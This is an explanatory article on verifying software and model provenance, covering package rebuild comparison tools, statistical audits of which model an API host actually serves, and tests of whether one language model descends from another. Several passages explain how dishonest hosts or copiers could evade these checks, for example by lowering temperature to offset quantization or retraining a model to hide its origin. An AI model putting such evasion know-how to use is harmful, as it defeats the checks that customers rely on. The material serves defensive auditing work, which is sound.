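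Even a provenance attestation can point to the wrong commit. For version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun, the attestation named the commit that started the release process. The project updated its version number in the next commit, so when Dietrich, Sun and colleagues rebuilt the package from the named commit, they got version 1.5.1. The developers of the rebuild tool have since fixed this problem.

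Sources can differ even when both builders choose the right commit, because many projects generate code during the build. *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (Dietrich and Hassanshahi, 2026) examines 85 releases of 28 popular Java packages whose sources differed in more than comments and formatting. The network library Netty writes a shortened commit identifier into its code, and one build had used seven characters while the other had used ten. ANTLR, which generates code for reading structured text, produced differing files over ten builds of the same project. Only three of the 28 packages showed signs that the two builders had used different commits.

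### Python packages and a record of each rule

Most Python users install packages as *wheels*, which are ready-made archives. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues tried to rebuild 10,449 releases that contained only Python code, using OSS-Rebuild and a second tool, macaron. They then compared the Python files in each published wheel with those in the repository the tool had identified. If the files matched apart from comments and formatting, the researchers used their own tool, daleq4py, to compare the published wheel with the rebuilt one.

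| | macaron | OSS-Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Identical to the published wheel | 1,092 | 1,131 |
| Source shown to be equivalent | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Wheel then shown to be equivalent | 3,588 | 4,374 |

daleq4py therefore accepted between three and four times as many releases as a hash comparison would have. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues give its success rates as 60.2 and 78.9 per cent, which are shares of the releases with equivalent source. As shares of all the releases attempted, they are 34 and 42 per cent.

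The tool begins by turning each wheel into a list of facts. These are three from the package absl-py:

| Fact | File | Property | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | WHEEL | Generator | setuptools (75.6.0) |
| F3 | app.py | Hash | d16269… |
| F4 | app.py | Hash after normalization | 5985fb… |

F1 records the program that packed the wheel. One rule removes this fact if the program is on a list of trusted build tools. To compute F4, daleq4py parses the Python code, discards the comments and rewrites the code in a uniform format. Another rule then removes F3 and keeps F4. If someone rebuilt the package with a newer version of setuptools and an extra comment in `app.py`, F1 and F3 would change but F4 would not.

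Other rules ignore the version of the metadata format, the folder that holds the licence, and the difference between Windows and Unix line endings. The tool also drops RECORD, a file that lists the hash of every other file in the wheel and so changes whenever any of them does. This loses no information because daleq4py has already computed those hashes. It then writes out the remaining facts for each wheel as text and accepts the wheels if the two texts are identical.

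An engineer can check how the tool reached its verdict. Each remaining fact has a label such as `R_CONTENT[F4]`, meaning the rule R_CONTENT produced it from fact F4. The tool also records which facts it removed and under which rule. If two wheels don't match, an ordinary text comparison shows the facts on which they differ. The record leaves out text-matching tests and conditions that require some fact to be absent, so the engineer has to read the rule itself to check those. The tool's developers have not yet studied how well this works for engineers in practice.

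### Could a rule hide an attack?

A rule that removes differences might also remove the one an attacker introduced. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues think this concern is largely unjustified, because they designed the rules to remove only information that doesn't affect what a package does. They acknowledge that they base this claim on their own careful review of the rules, not on a machine-checked proof. They report no trials with tampered wheels, so daleq4py's detection rate is unknown.

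daleq4py's rules seem hard to exploit. Suppose an attacker wants Invoice Reader's published wheel to send each invoice to an outside address. If he edits a Python file, its normalized hash changes. If he puts the malicious code in a separate package and adds that package as a dependency, the list of dependencies changes, because the rule for dependencies ignores only differences in such things as capital letters and quotation marks. He could hide data in a pattern of Windows and Unix line endings, but he would also need code to read it. He might also try to forge one of the tool's own facts by adding a metadata field with the name daleq4py uses for a hash, but the tool renames any such field and issues a warning.

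The closest test to a trial with tampered packages is in the 2024 work on Java. Dietrich and colleagues ran several tools on pairs of classes that the tools should report as different. There were 14,384 pairs with changes that would break other programs, 141,585 with small automatic edits to the bytecode, and 202 with security fixes. The disassembler comparison distinguished 99.6 per cent of the first group and, after rounding, 100 per cent of each of the other two. jNorm did nearly as well on the first group and detected every security fix, but it failed with errors on most of the automatically edited classes. A loose similarity score, at level 4, detected only 17 per cent of the security fixes, so it would be of little use against an attacker.

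In one case, the disassembler missed a constant that had changed from 123 to 124, because it leaves out constants that a class defines but doesn't use. Such misses were rare, but nobody had designed the test changes to escape detection. An attacker can study a public tool and look for this kind of gap.

Dietrich and Hassanshahi tried to keep such gaps out of DALEQ. They rejected two of jNorm's rules, including one that ignores compiler-generated methods, because those methods are part of what the program does. They also attached conditions to rules that would otherwise be unsafe. For example, older compilers check that an object exists by calling `getClass`, and newer ones call `requireNonNull`. Treating the two calls as the same could hide a real change, because they return different values, so DALEQ does it only where the surrounding instructions copy the object before the call and discard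 the returned value afterwards. Two of DALEQ's rules are safe only for programs that don't use reflection, and cautious users can switch them off.

A rule for ignoring harmless differences can easily be too broad. In their comparison, Solarin and colleagues listed generated files named `_version.py` as harmless metadata. Python runs such a file when a program imports it, so an attacker could put code there if a rule accepted any change to it. A safe rule would have to check that the file contains only a version number.

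### What people still have to review

DALEQ left 3,384 pairs of Java classes unmatched. Many differed in ways that compilers commonly cause, such as an extra type check or a different name for a generated method. In 152 pairs, a constant had changed. Some of these constants were file paths from the build machines. Such differences are probably harmless, but a changed path can also direct a program to a file it shouldn't open. Dietrich and Hassanshahi say changed constants could indicate a compromised file and need further investigation.

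For Python, daleq4py could not match 2,372 of macaron's wheels and 1,167 of OSS-Rebuild's, although their source was equivalent. *No Snake Oil* does not break these down by cause. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues expect further rules to match more of them, so they regard their success rates as lower bounds. It is unclear how many of these mismatches are false alarms until somebody examines a sample by hand.

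The releases that failed the source check may deserve more attention. The success rates exclude these releases, which numbered 1,146 for macaron and 367 for OSS-Rebuild. Some failed for innocent reasons, such as a missing file or code that the project generates during the build. But the check compares the repository with the published wheel, so a wheel to which an attacker had added malicious Python code would also fail. A firm that adopted this method would therefore have to treat a failed source check as a possible attack, rather than set the release aside as impossible to compare.

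## Allowing for measured noise: which model is an API serving?

A firm that uses a hosted model never receives the model file, so it has nothing to hash or rewrite in a standard form. Suppose the accounting firm stops running Invoice Reader's model on its laptops and pays a hosting company to serve it. The firm sends each invoice through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over a network, and gets text back. The host claims to serve Dana's model at full precision, but it would save money by running a 4-bit copy or passing every tenth request to a smaller model.

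Dana publishes the weights, so the firm can run the same model on a machine it trusts and compare its answers with the API's. But two genuine copies of a model often answer the same request differently, so one mismatch doesn't prove that the API is serving a different model. The firm has to measure how much the answers of genuine copies differ, then check whether the API's answers differ from the trusted copy's by more than that.

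### Why honest servers disagree

The largest source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving program turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random. Two runs will soon draw different tokens, and everything after that point may differ too.

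At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest logit instead of drawing one at random, but the answers can still vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at temperature zero through the same software and model, produced 80 different outputs.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of such terms for each logit, in an order that depends on the type of GPU, the software version and how many requests the server is handling at once. Some models, known as *mixture-of-experts* models, also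 send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the choice can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch, so an honest host's answer may depend on how busy the host is.

Engineers can remove most of this numerical noise with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the load. The firm could then go back to exact comparison, but only if it had the same GPU and the same serving software as the host.

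Hosts also make choices that affect the answers more than rounding does. They set a default temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add their own system prompt, often without documenting it. The firm has to decide whether such choices count as noise, and the tests below differ in how they treat them.

### From noise to a threshold

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the statistical form of the problem. It tests whether a set of answers from the API and a set from a trusted copy of the model could come from the same distribution.

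Most later methods follow a similar procedure. The firm picks a score that rises as answers differ more from the trusted copy's. It computes the score for many batches of answers from servers it knows are running the genuine model, then sets the threshold so that, for example, only about 1 per cent of those batches score above it.

An honest host with a different GPU may be noisier than those servers and constantly trigger false alarms. The firm can add more kinds of server to its honest set, but that raises the threshold and, as with rebuilt model files, makes it easier for a dishonest host to serve a different model undetected.

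### DiFR: replaying the random draws

The DiFR ("divergence from reference") method removes the largest source of variation by having the host and the verifier use the same random numbers.

Many serving programs draw a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the token with the highest total. (They multiply the random number by the temperature first.) A *seed*, a starting value for the random number generator, fixes all these numbers in advance. If the firm knows the seed, it can repeat the draw, and any disagreement must come from the logits or from a host that didn't follow the agreed procedure. Here is an invented example at a temperature of 1:

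| Token | Shared random number | Host's logit | Host's total | Verifier's logit | Verifier's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sum" | 0.52 | 4.60 | 5.12 | 4.60 | 5.12 |
| "total" | 0.10 | 5.00 | 5.10 | 5.03 | 5.13 |

The host writes "sum", while the verifier would have written "total". The score for this position is the verifier's total for its own choice minus its total for the host's choice, or 5.13 − 5.12 = 0.01. Rounding produces differences this small. If the verifier's total for "sum" had been 3.12, the score would have been 2.01, which rounding could hardly explain. When both choose the same token, the score is zero.

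The verifier feeds the host's whole answer through the model in one pass instead of generating it again. It scores each token given the host's preceding tokens, so an early disagreement doesn't invalidate the later scores. It caps very large scores before averaging over the batch, so that a few unusual tokens can't dominate the result.

To find out how well this works, Karvonen and colleagues generated answers to 2,000 prompts with three models under three kinds of configuration:

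| Kind | What they ran |
|---|---|
| Reference | The vLLM serving program with 16-bit weights, a temperature of 1.0 and a fixed seed |
| Correct but noisy (the benign controls) | The same settings on another type of GPU, on four GPUs working together, or with Hugging Face's software in place of vLLM |
| Faulty | 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits saves memory. The researchers also simulated a bug that makes the sampler ignore the logits for 1 per cent of tokens and pick at random from the top few.

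They report results as an AUC, the probability that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also compute an AUC restricted to false alarm rates below 1 per cent, which matters more to a firm that doesn't want to accuse an honest host.

For the two smaller models, each with 8 billion parameters, the method separated 4-bit weights and wrong seeds from honest service after 100 to 500 tokens, or about a page of text. Detecting the 8-bit cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because a slightly faulty server often picks the same token as an honest one more than 95 per cent of the time, and matching tokens score zero. Mixing several types of GPU and software in the honest set made almost no difference.

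The third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with much larger benign noise. The test still detected 4-bit weights, with an AUC above 0.999 at 300 tokens. It did not reliably detect the temperature of 1.1, as the AUC was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens, and at false alarm rates below 1 per cent the test did no better than chance. Its performance recovered when the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the host, because the honest set was then less varied.

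Those results also depend on what is counted as honest. For this model, Hugging Face's software disagreed with the reference by an average of 0.06 per token, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit weights. These averages leave out tokens that the verifier's own filters would have excluded, which were more common with the 4-bit weights. Karvonen and colleagues judged the Hugging Face difference too large to accept as noise, so they reported those runs separately from the main analysis for this model. They say that users must ultimately decide whether such a difference is acceptable. That is reasonable, but a host that runs the correct weights in widely used software would fail the resulting test, and its customers might mistake this for fraud.

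A simpler score, *cross-entropy*, measures how unlikely the host's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. It needs no seed, and it detected the higher temperature that DiFR missed. But a host can easily cheat it. Quantization makes the tokens slightly less likely, and the host can offset this by lowering the temperature. When the researchers tuned the temperature of a quantized Llama model in this way, detection by cross-entropy fell almost to chance, while DiFR still worked.

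A second version of DiFR compares the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each logit. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, since activations differ even when the chosen tokens match. However, the host has to record and send a compressed copy of the activations, and they don't show that it sampled its answer properly. A host could write any text, run the correct model over it and send genuine activations.

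The main version also needs some cooperation. The host must accept a seed and sample in a way the verifier can repeat. At temperature zero there is no random draw to repeat, so anyone with the weights can test any host. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, comparing their scores with those of four configurations run locally:

| Service | Result |
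|---|---|
| Groq | Between the 16-bit reference and the same model with an 8-bit cache, consistent with its advertised near-16-bit service |
| SiliconFlow | Close to the 8-bit model, which is what it advertised |
| Hyperbolic, Cerebras, DeepInfra | Further from the 16-bit reference |

Two of the three services with high scores, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older chat template (the wrapper that marks where the user's message begins and ends) with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of the difference, but the researchers did not separate its effect from other causes. They warn against reading a high score as a sign of poor quality. An audit at temperature zero also can't establish which model handles other requests, because a dishonest host could serve the right model only at that setting.

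### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Most hosts don't offer a shared seed, and the firm may not want to test only at temperature zero. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one ordinary answer per prompt from the host.

For each prompt, the firm also generates many answers, typically 100, with its trusted copy. It scores these and the host's answer, then ranks the host's answer among them. If that answer scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank is 0.37. When the host runs the same model, its answer comes from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host runs another model, the ranks tend to cluster, for instance near 1 when its answers are consistently less typical.

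At each position in the response, the firm lists the vocabulary from most to least probable under the trusted model and finds the host's token's place in that list. The score is the average of the logarithms of these places. Zhu and colleagues chose it over four others because it best separated models in their own trials. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard test of evenness, then gives a *p-value*, the probability that ranks at least this uneven would arise by chance if the models were the same. The firm raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05, so about one in 20 audits of honest hosts will give a false alarm.

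For the same number of API requests, the test had more statistical power than two alternatives, including the one from *Model Equality Testing*, in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried. These included quantized models, hidden system prompts and fine-tuned models. But the test can miss small differences between models. Karvonen and colleagues report that it did not reliably distinguish 8-bit models from the originals, while DiFR did so within a few thousand tokens.

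The test also doesn't allow for differences in how the model is served. Its starting hypothesis is that the host and the trusted copy behave identically, with the same temperature and other sampling settings, so it allows only for the randomness of sampling. If the host penalises repetition and the firm doesn't know, that setting alone may trigger an alarm.

### IRIS: how many queries are enough?

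A host that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to detect, because most of its answers still come from the model it claims to serve. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that calculates in advance how many queries are needed to detect this kind of substitution.

IRIS asks the host for short random strings, such as 16 coin flips or 8 digits. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and each model has its own biases. With its reasoning effort set to minimal, for example, gpt-oss-120b began 41 per cent of its digit strings with 274. The auditor first collects strings from the trusted model and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to recognise them. A string that looks sufficiently unlike the trusted model's output is called a *tell*.

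Suppose the host sends a share *ε* of requests to the substitute, and a substitute's string is a tell with probability *q*. Each query then produces a tell from the substitute with probability *εq*. The probability that *m* independent queries produce none is

(1 − *εq*)^*m* ≤ e^(−*εqm*).

To keep the chance of missing the substitution below *δ*, the auditor sets the right-hand side equal to *δ* and solves for *m*:

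*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*).

If the auditor accepts a 5 per cent chance of a miss, the host diverts a tenth of its traffic, and half of the substitute's strings are tells, then *m* = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 3.00 / 0.05, or about 60 queries. If the host diverts only 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 600.

This budget is for a rule that raises an alarm at the first tell, so it is valid only if the trusted model almost never produces one. If 1 per cent of honest strings were tells, 60 queries would give at least one false tell 45 per cent of the time. To keep the false alarm rate at 5 per cent over 60 queries, fewer than about 1 in 1,200 honest strings can be tells. Confirming that takes roughly 3,600 strings from the trusted model with no tells. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many reference strings are needed, and found that 1,000 were too few for one of their two main types of request.

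When honest tells are more common, the auditor has to count tells and test whether there are too many. The number of queries then grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*, so catching half the share takes four times as many. The researchers used a test of this kind for their largest trial, in which they mixed answers from 17 commercial and open models in known proportions. With 80 queries per audit, the results were:

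| Share of requests diverted | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

At a 10 per cent share, 80 queries therefore did much worse than the formula suggests for 60. The table also favours IRIS because it covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinguishable enough in a preliminary check. The false alarm rate averaged about 2 per cent, but it was much higher for a few pairs. For one pair it was 56 per cent, which a more careful version of the test reduced to 39 per cent.

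IRIS deliberately ignores small changes in temperature. Zhang and colleagues argue that a host that charges by the token gains nothing by changing it. Their results mostly agree with the intention, though larger changes of setting did raise alarms:

| What the host served for every request | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Same model, same settings | 0% |
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
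| Same model, much higher temperature | 30% |
| Same model, temperature zero | 60% |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

A firm that has tuned Invoice Reader for a low temperature might want to know about all of these, but one that only wants to get the model it pays for would have to treat the alarms in rows two to five as false.

Quantization is one of the cheats that IRIS is meant to catch. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best with larger models and longer strings. When the strings were 16 bits long, 35 per cent of those from a 4-bit copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model were tells, as were all of those from a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-parameter model. Asking for a single number between 1 and 100 did not work for the smallest model once the researchers removed clues from the length and format of the answers.

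They also compared providers that officially serve the same open model, and could distinguish 14 out of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in quantization and low-level software. But the services with different declared precision also belonged to different companies, so nobody can tell from the outputs how much of the difference was due to precision. Still, a firm that uses one provider as its reference and then switches to another should expect an alarm, even if both run the weights they advertise.

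### API-TAIL: calibrating on many honest configurations

The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that the host runs the advertised model under *some* acceptable serving configuration, and it raises an alarm only if the answers fit no such configuration. It uses one answer to each of about 200 prompts.

The test begins with how surprising each answer is to a trusted copy of the model. The *surprisal* of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. This is 0.7 for a token with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. A high total isn't suspicious in itself, since some prompts allow many different answers. The test therefore subtracts the surprisal that the model would have expected at each position, *H*, and divides by the standard deviation:

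*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²,

where *s* is the surprisal of each token, *σ*² its variance under the model, and the sums run over all tokens in the answer.

Next, the test finds a temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch sum to roughly zero. If an honest host uses an unusual temperature or a mild penalty, all its answers shift together, and this step removes most of the shift. If a substitute model handles one request in ten, a few answers remain unusual at any temperature. The test then counts the answers with *z* above 3.

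If only temperature varied, *z* would exceed 3 in roughly one answer in 740, so 200 honest answers would rarely contain more than one such answer. Penalties and system prompts push more answers above 3. Mei and colleagues therefore ran the model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, varying the temperature, token filters, penalties, system prompt and precision. For each configuration, they found the count that honest batches exceed only 5 per cent of the time, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold.

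They then tested 26 real services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Seventeen served Qwen3.8-27B and nine served Gemma-4-31B-it. The researchers sent each service short requests with fixed settings and a limit of 30 tokens, and ordinary requests with the host's own settings and up to 400 tokens. This gives four panels, with a limit of 0.10 on the false alarm rate of any one service:

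| Panel | Alarm if more than | Highest false alarm rate | The same, without penalties in calibration | Power at 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 7 of 200 | 0.035 | 0.269 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 5 of 200 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short | 8 of 200 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 5 of 200 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

The power figures are for one main substitute per model. For Qwen this was the previous release, which is the hardest to distinguish, and for Gemma it was a mixture-of-experts relative. At 10 per cent substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. On the first panel, roughly eight of those 20 have to look unusual before the test raises an alarm, which happened in only a third of audits. With 400 requests, power rose to 0.62. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from an unrelated family, was much easier to detect, with a power of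 1.00 on all four panels.

The table's range of 0.33 to 1.00 leaves out the worst result. The test almost never detected the previous Qwen release when it was served from its developer's own platform and gave ordinary, longer answers. Power was 0.00 at 10 per cent substitution and stayed below 0.10 even with 400 requests and 25 per cent substitution.

The fourth column of the table gives the results after Mei and colleagues removed the five configurations with penalties from the calibration. On the first panel, the test then raised a false alarm in 26.9 per cent of audits of an honest service run by Qwen's own developer. The researchers knew to include penalties because their earlier study of this host had found that it applies a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that have already appeared. A firm auditing an unfamiliar host lacks such knowledge, and an undocumented setting outside its calibration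 could cause the same kind of false alarm.

The low false alarm rates also depend on which services the researchers counted. They excluded ten that served 4-bit floating-point weights, ignored the temperature setting or documented that they add their own system prompt. For one service that openly adds its own system prompt, 79 per cent of audits with short requests and 99 per cent with ordinary ones raised an alarm. The researchers classed the remaining services as honest from their published details and a brief check that they obeyed the temperature setting. If one of these services was serving the wrong model, its low alarm rate means that the audits usually failed to detect it.

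Allowing for legitimate variation weakens other tests more. Mei and colleagues adapted the rank-based test and the *Model Equality Testing* method to the same set of legitimate configurations. On the short requests, neither detected any of the 10 per cent substitutions, because accepting every legitimate configuration required thresholds so high that the substitute's few answers could not push the result past them. API-TAIL also loses all its power on three of the four panels without the temperature step.

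DiFR, IRIS and API-TAIL disagree about which changes are legitimate:

| Change | DiFR | IRIS | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher temperature | Fault | Outside the audit's scope | Legitimate |
| 4-bit weights | Fault | Fault | Legitimate in calibration |
| Different serving software | Legitimate, unless the difference is too large | Often triggers an alarm | Legitimate |

Their detection and false alarm rates are therefore not comparable.

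### Watching an endpoint over time

A host that passes an audit today may change its model tomorrow. Stability Monitor, a system from March 2026, watches *endpoints* (the addresses at which hosts offer their models) for such changes by comparing each endpoint's recent answers with its earlier ones.

Comparing an endpoint with its own past has two advantages. The firm doesn't need a trusted copy of the model, which DiFR, API-TAIL and the rank-based test require, so it can monitor a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. It also learns roughly when the change happened, so it can check which invoices it processed afterwards.

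However, the endpoint's past behaviour is a weaker reference than a trusted copy. If the host was already serving a 4-bit model when monitoring began, that model becomes the baseline and nothing looks wrong. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A firm that tested an unchanged endpoint every week at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would get two or three a year, unless it required stronger evidence from each test or combined the evidence across weeks.

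Suppose the alarm is real and Invoice Reader's answers did change on the first Tuesday in June. The host may have announced an upgrade that nobody at the firm noticed, switched to the 8-bit weights its contract permits, started passing requests to a cheaper model, or made a mistake. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. Any of these can change the answers, and the size of the change doesn't identify the cause, because switching serving software can change them as much as quantization does.

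To choose between the explanations, the firm needs to know which version the host declared for the date in question. A useful declaration would identify the weights by their hash and state the precision, the sampling settings, the chat template and any system prompt. If the weights are open, the firm could then run the declared configuration itself and test the endpoint against it. If the June answers match the configuration declared for June, the change was an upgrade or a permitted quantization, and the firm can tell which from the declaration. If they don't match, the host is serving something other than what it declared, although the test can't show whether the mismatch is deliberate.

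The declaration also has to be specific enough to test. "Llama 3.1 8B" is compatible with both chat templates that Karvonen and colleagues found, and with any precision. The declaration should also be signed and dated, or a host could write it after a customer complains.

For closed models, customers can't run the declared configuration, so they can compare the endpoint only with its own past behaviour and with what the provider says about it. The term *referential security*, from the title of Ristea and Mavroudis's paper, concerns the link between a model's name and the system evaluated under that name. The configuration identifiers that Ristea and Mavroudis logged from OpenAI could serve as a partial declaration if OpenAI documented what the identifiers cover. A customer could then check whether a shift in behaviour coincided with a new identifier. At present, a shift without a new identifier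 might be noise, a change that the identifier doesn't cover, or a substitution.

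## Allowing for legitimate modification: does one model descend from another?

Suppose researchers find a back door in a popular open model, and the accounting firm wants to know whether Dana built Invoice Reader's model from it. The tests for served models can't answer this, because they look for differences, and Dana would have introduced many by fine-tuning the model on invoices and then quantizing it. Dana may have a similar question if a competitor sells a model that seems suspiciously similar to hers and claims to have trained it from scratch.

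A test for descent has to recognise a parent model despite legitimate changes such as fine-tuning, quantization, conversion to another file format and *merging*, which combines the weights of several models. It must also avoid reporting descent between unrelated models, because independently trained models can share an architecture, training data or a *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into tokens.

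### Comparing a model with unrelated ones

Nikolić and colleagues developed a method that requires only sending prompts to each model. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning changes a model much less than training from scratch would, so a fine-tuned model keeps much of its parent's behavior.

They had five language models write thousands of unfinished sentences of 5 to 20 words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". They avoided famous phrases, which nearly every model would complete in the same way. For each prompt, they recorded only the next token that each model considered most likely. The agreement score *μ* of two models is the share of the *T* prompts on which they chose the same token:

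*μ* = (number of matching tokens) / *T*.

A score of 40 per cent means little by itself, since unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The tester therefore computes the suspect model's agreement with several control models, which resemble the alleged parent in purpose and ability but are not ancestors of the suspect. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts:

| Compared with the suspect | Agreement | p-value | Must not exceed |
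|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged parent | 40% | | |
| Control A | 28% | below 0.000001 | 0.017 |
| Control B | 31% | 0.00001 | 0.025 |
| Control C | 35% | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Each p-value comes from a z-test, a standard comparison of two proportions, whose null hypothesis is that the alleged parent is no closer to the suspect than the control is. The limits in the last column follow the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/*m*, 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on up to 0.05. The tester declares descent only if the alleged parent passes every comparison. If Control C had agreed with the suspect on 37 per cent of prompts, its p-value would have been 0.084, and the tester would not have declared descent.

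The 5 per cent limit covers only chance in the choice of prompts. A pass shows that the suspect is closer to the alleged parent than to any of the controls, but descent may not be the reason. Two independent medical models might agree often because they were trained on similar texts, and if all the controls are general-purpose models, one of the medical models will look like the other's parent. A control that secretly descends from the alleged parent causes the opposite error by raising the baseline and hiding a real relationship.

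Using more prompts doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. With 3,000 prompts instead of 1,000, the gap between 40 and 37 per cent gives a p-value of 0.008, so the alleged parent would pass the test. A larger test can detect slight resemblances, which are less likely to come from descent.

### How well the comparison works

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, in two benchmarks. Bench-A has 10 base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 models that their publishers describe as fine-tuned versions of those. Bench-B covers smaller models and includes 57 base models, 383 parent–child pairs and 148 models with no known relatives. Its record of which models are related is less reliable, because the researchers inferred some of the relationships from names, descriptions or similar weights.

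In the main trials, the tester did not know which base model the suspect model might descend from. It found the base model closest to the suspect and checked whether that base model was significantly closer than all the others.

| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
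| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Precision is the share of the tester's claims of descent that were correct, and recall is the share of true relationships that it found. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95 per cent and recall 80 to 90 per cent across the two benchmarks. Recall could not have been much higher, because the true parent was the closest model in only 93 per cent of cases in Bench-A and 89 per cent in Bench-B.

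These precision figures are weak evidence of how often the tester would accuse an independent developer. Every suspect in Bench-A had its parent among the candidates, so a mistake there meant naming the wrong parent. Precision rose to nearly 100 per cent when Nikolić and colleagues specified which parent to check, but they had made the false pairs by matching each child with a random non-parent. Models in a real dispute are probably more alike than these random pairs, because their similarity would have prompted the complaint.

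Some unrelated models look alike. Pairs of base models in Bench-B agreed on 33 per cent of prompts on average, but the large and medium versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreed on 64 per cent. Without the medium version among the controls, the large one could easily be mistaken for its parent. When the researchers used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on Bench-A and below 10 per cent on Bench-B.

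They also reduced the number of prompts needed by choosing those on which the known models disagreed most. This lowered the agreement between the two GPT-2 models from 64 to 16 per cent, and 500 prompts then worked as well as 3,000 had before. However, prompts chosen this way are no longer independent, so the statistical guarantee doesn't strictly apply. None of the trials involved anyone trying to hide a model's origin. A copier who knew the method could train the model to give different next tokens, and Nikolić and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

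### Longer lists of suspects

The firm may want to check Dana's model against every open model with a known flaw. If it runs a separate test for each of 20 candidates, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64.

With 50 candidates, the chance of at least one false accusation is 92 per cent. This assumes that the tests are independent. Tests on related candidates will tend to err together, so the true figure is lower, but it still rises as the list grows. With 20 candidates, the firm could bring the overall chance back below 5 per cent by allowing each test only a 0.25 per cent chance of a false accusation. Each accusation would then need stronger evidence, so the firm would miss more real parents.

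Extra controls don't cause this problem, because the alleged parent has to beat all of them, so adding one can only make an accusation harder. When there are several candidate parents, Nikolić and colleagues therefore test only the closest one and treat the rest as further controls. But this method can identify only one parent, while a merged model has several, and a model fine-tuned from a fine-tuned model also has a grandparent.

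*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* presents a method that returns a set of ancestors, which may be empty. It first measures the distance between the suspect and each candidate on every prompt. In the simplest version, the distance is 0 if the two models produce the same next token and 1 if they don't. The method then finds the candidate whose average distance is furthest below the average for the whole pool, after adjusting for how much its distances vary.

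To test whether that candidate stands out by more than chance, the method randomly reassigns the distances for each prompt among the candidates, which removes any real difference between them. It repeats this shuffle 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which some candidate stands out at least as much as the original candidate did before shuffling. If the p-value is at most 0.05, the method adds the original candidate to the set of ancestors and starts again with the remaining candidates.

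Suppose the pool has 50 models, and Dana's model agrees with its parent on 48 per cent of prompts, with its grandparent on 42 per cent and with each of the others on about 33 per cent. The first round identifies the parent and the second identifies the grandparent. In the third round, none of the remaining models stands out, so the method stops after identifying two models.

### What the guarantee covers

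As the number of prompts grows, the set is formally guaranteed to contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This limits missed ancestors, not false accusations, although the paper also refers to controlling false attribution. The shuffling test limits false accusations when the pool contains no relatives of the suspect and the unrelated models are all equally distant from it on average. The test then has about a 5 per cent chance of naming any model, however large the pool is. But models from the same family as the suspect are likely to be closer than the rest, as the GPT-2 example suggests.

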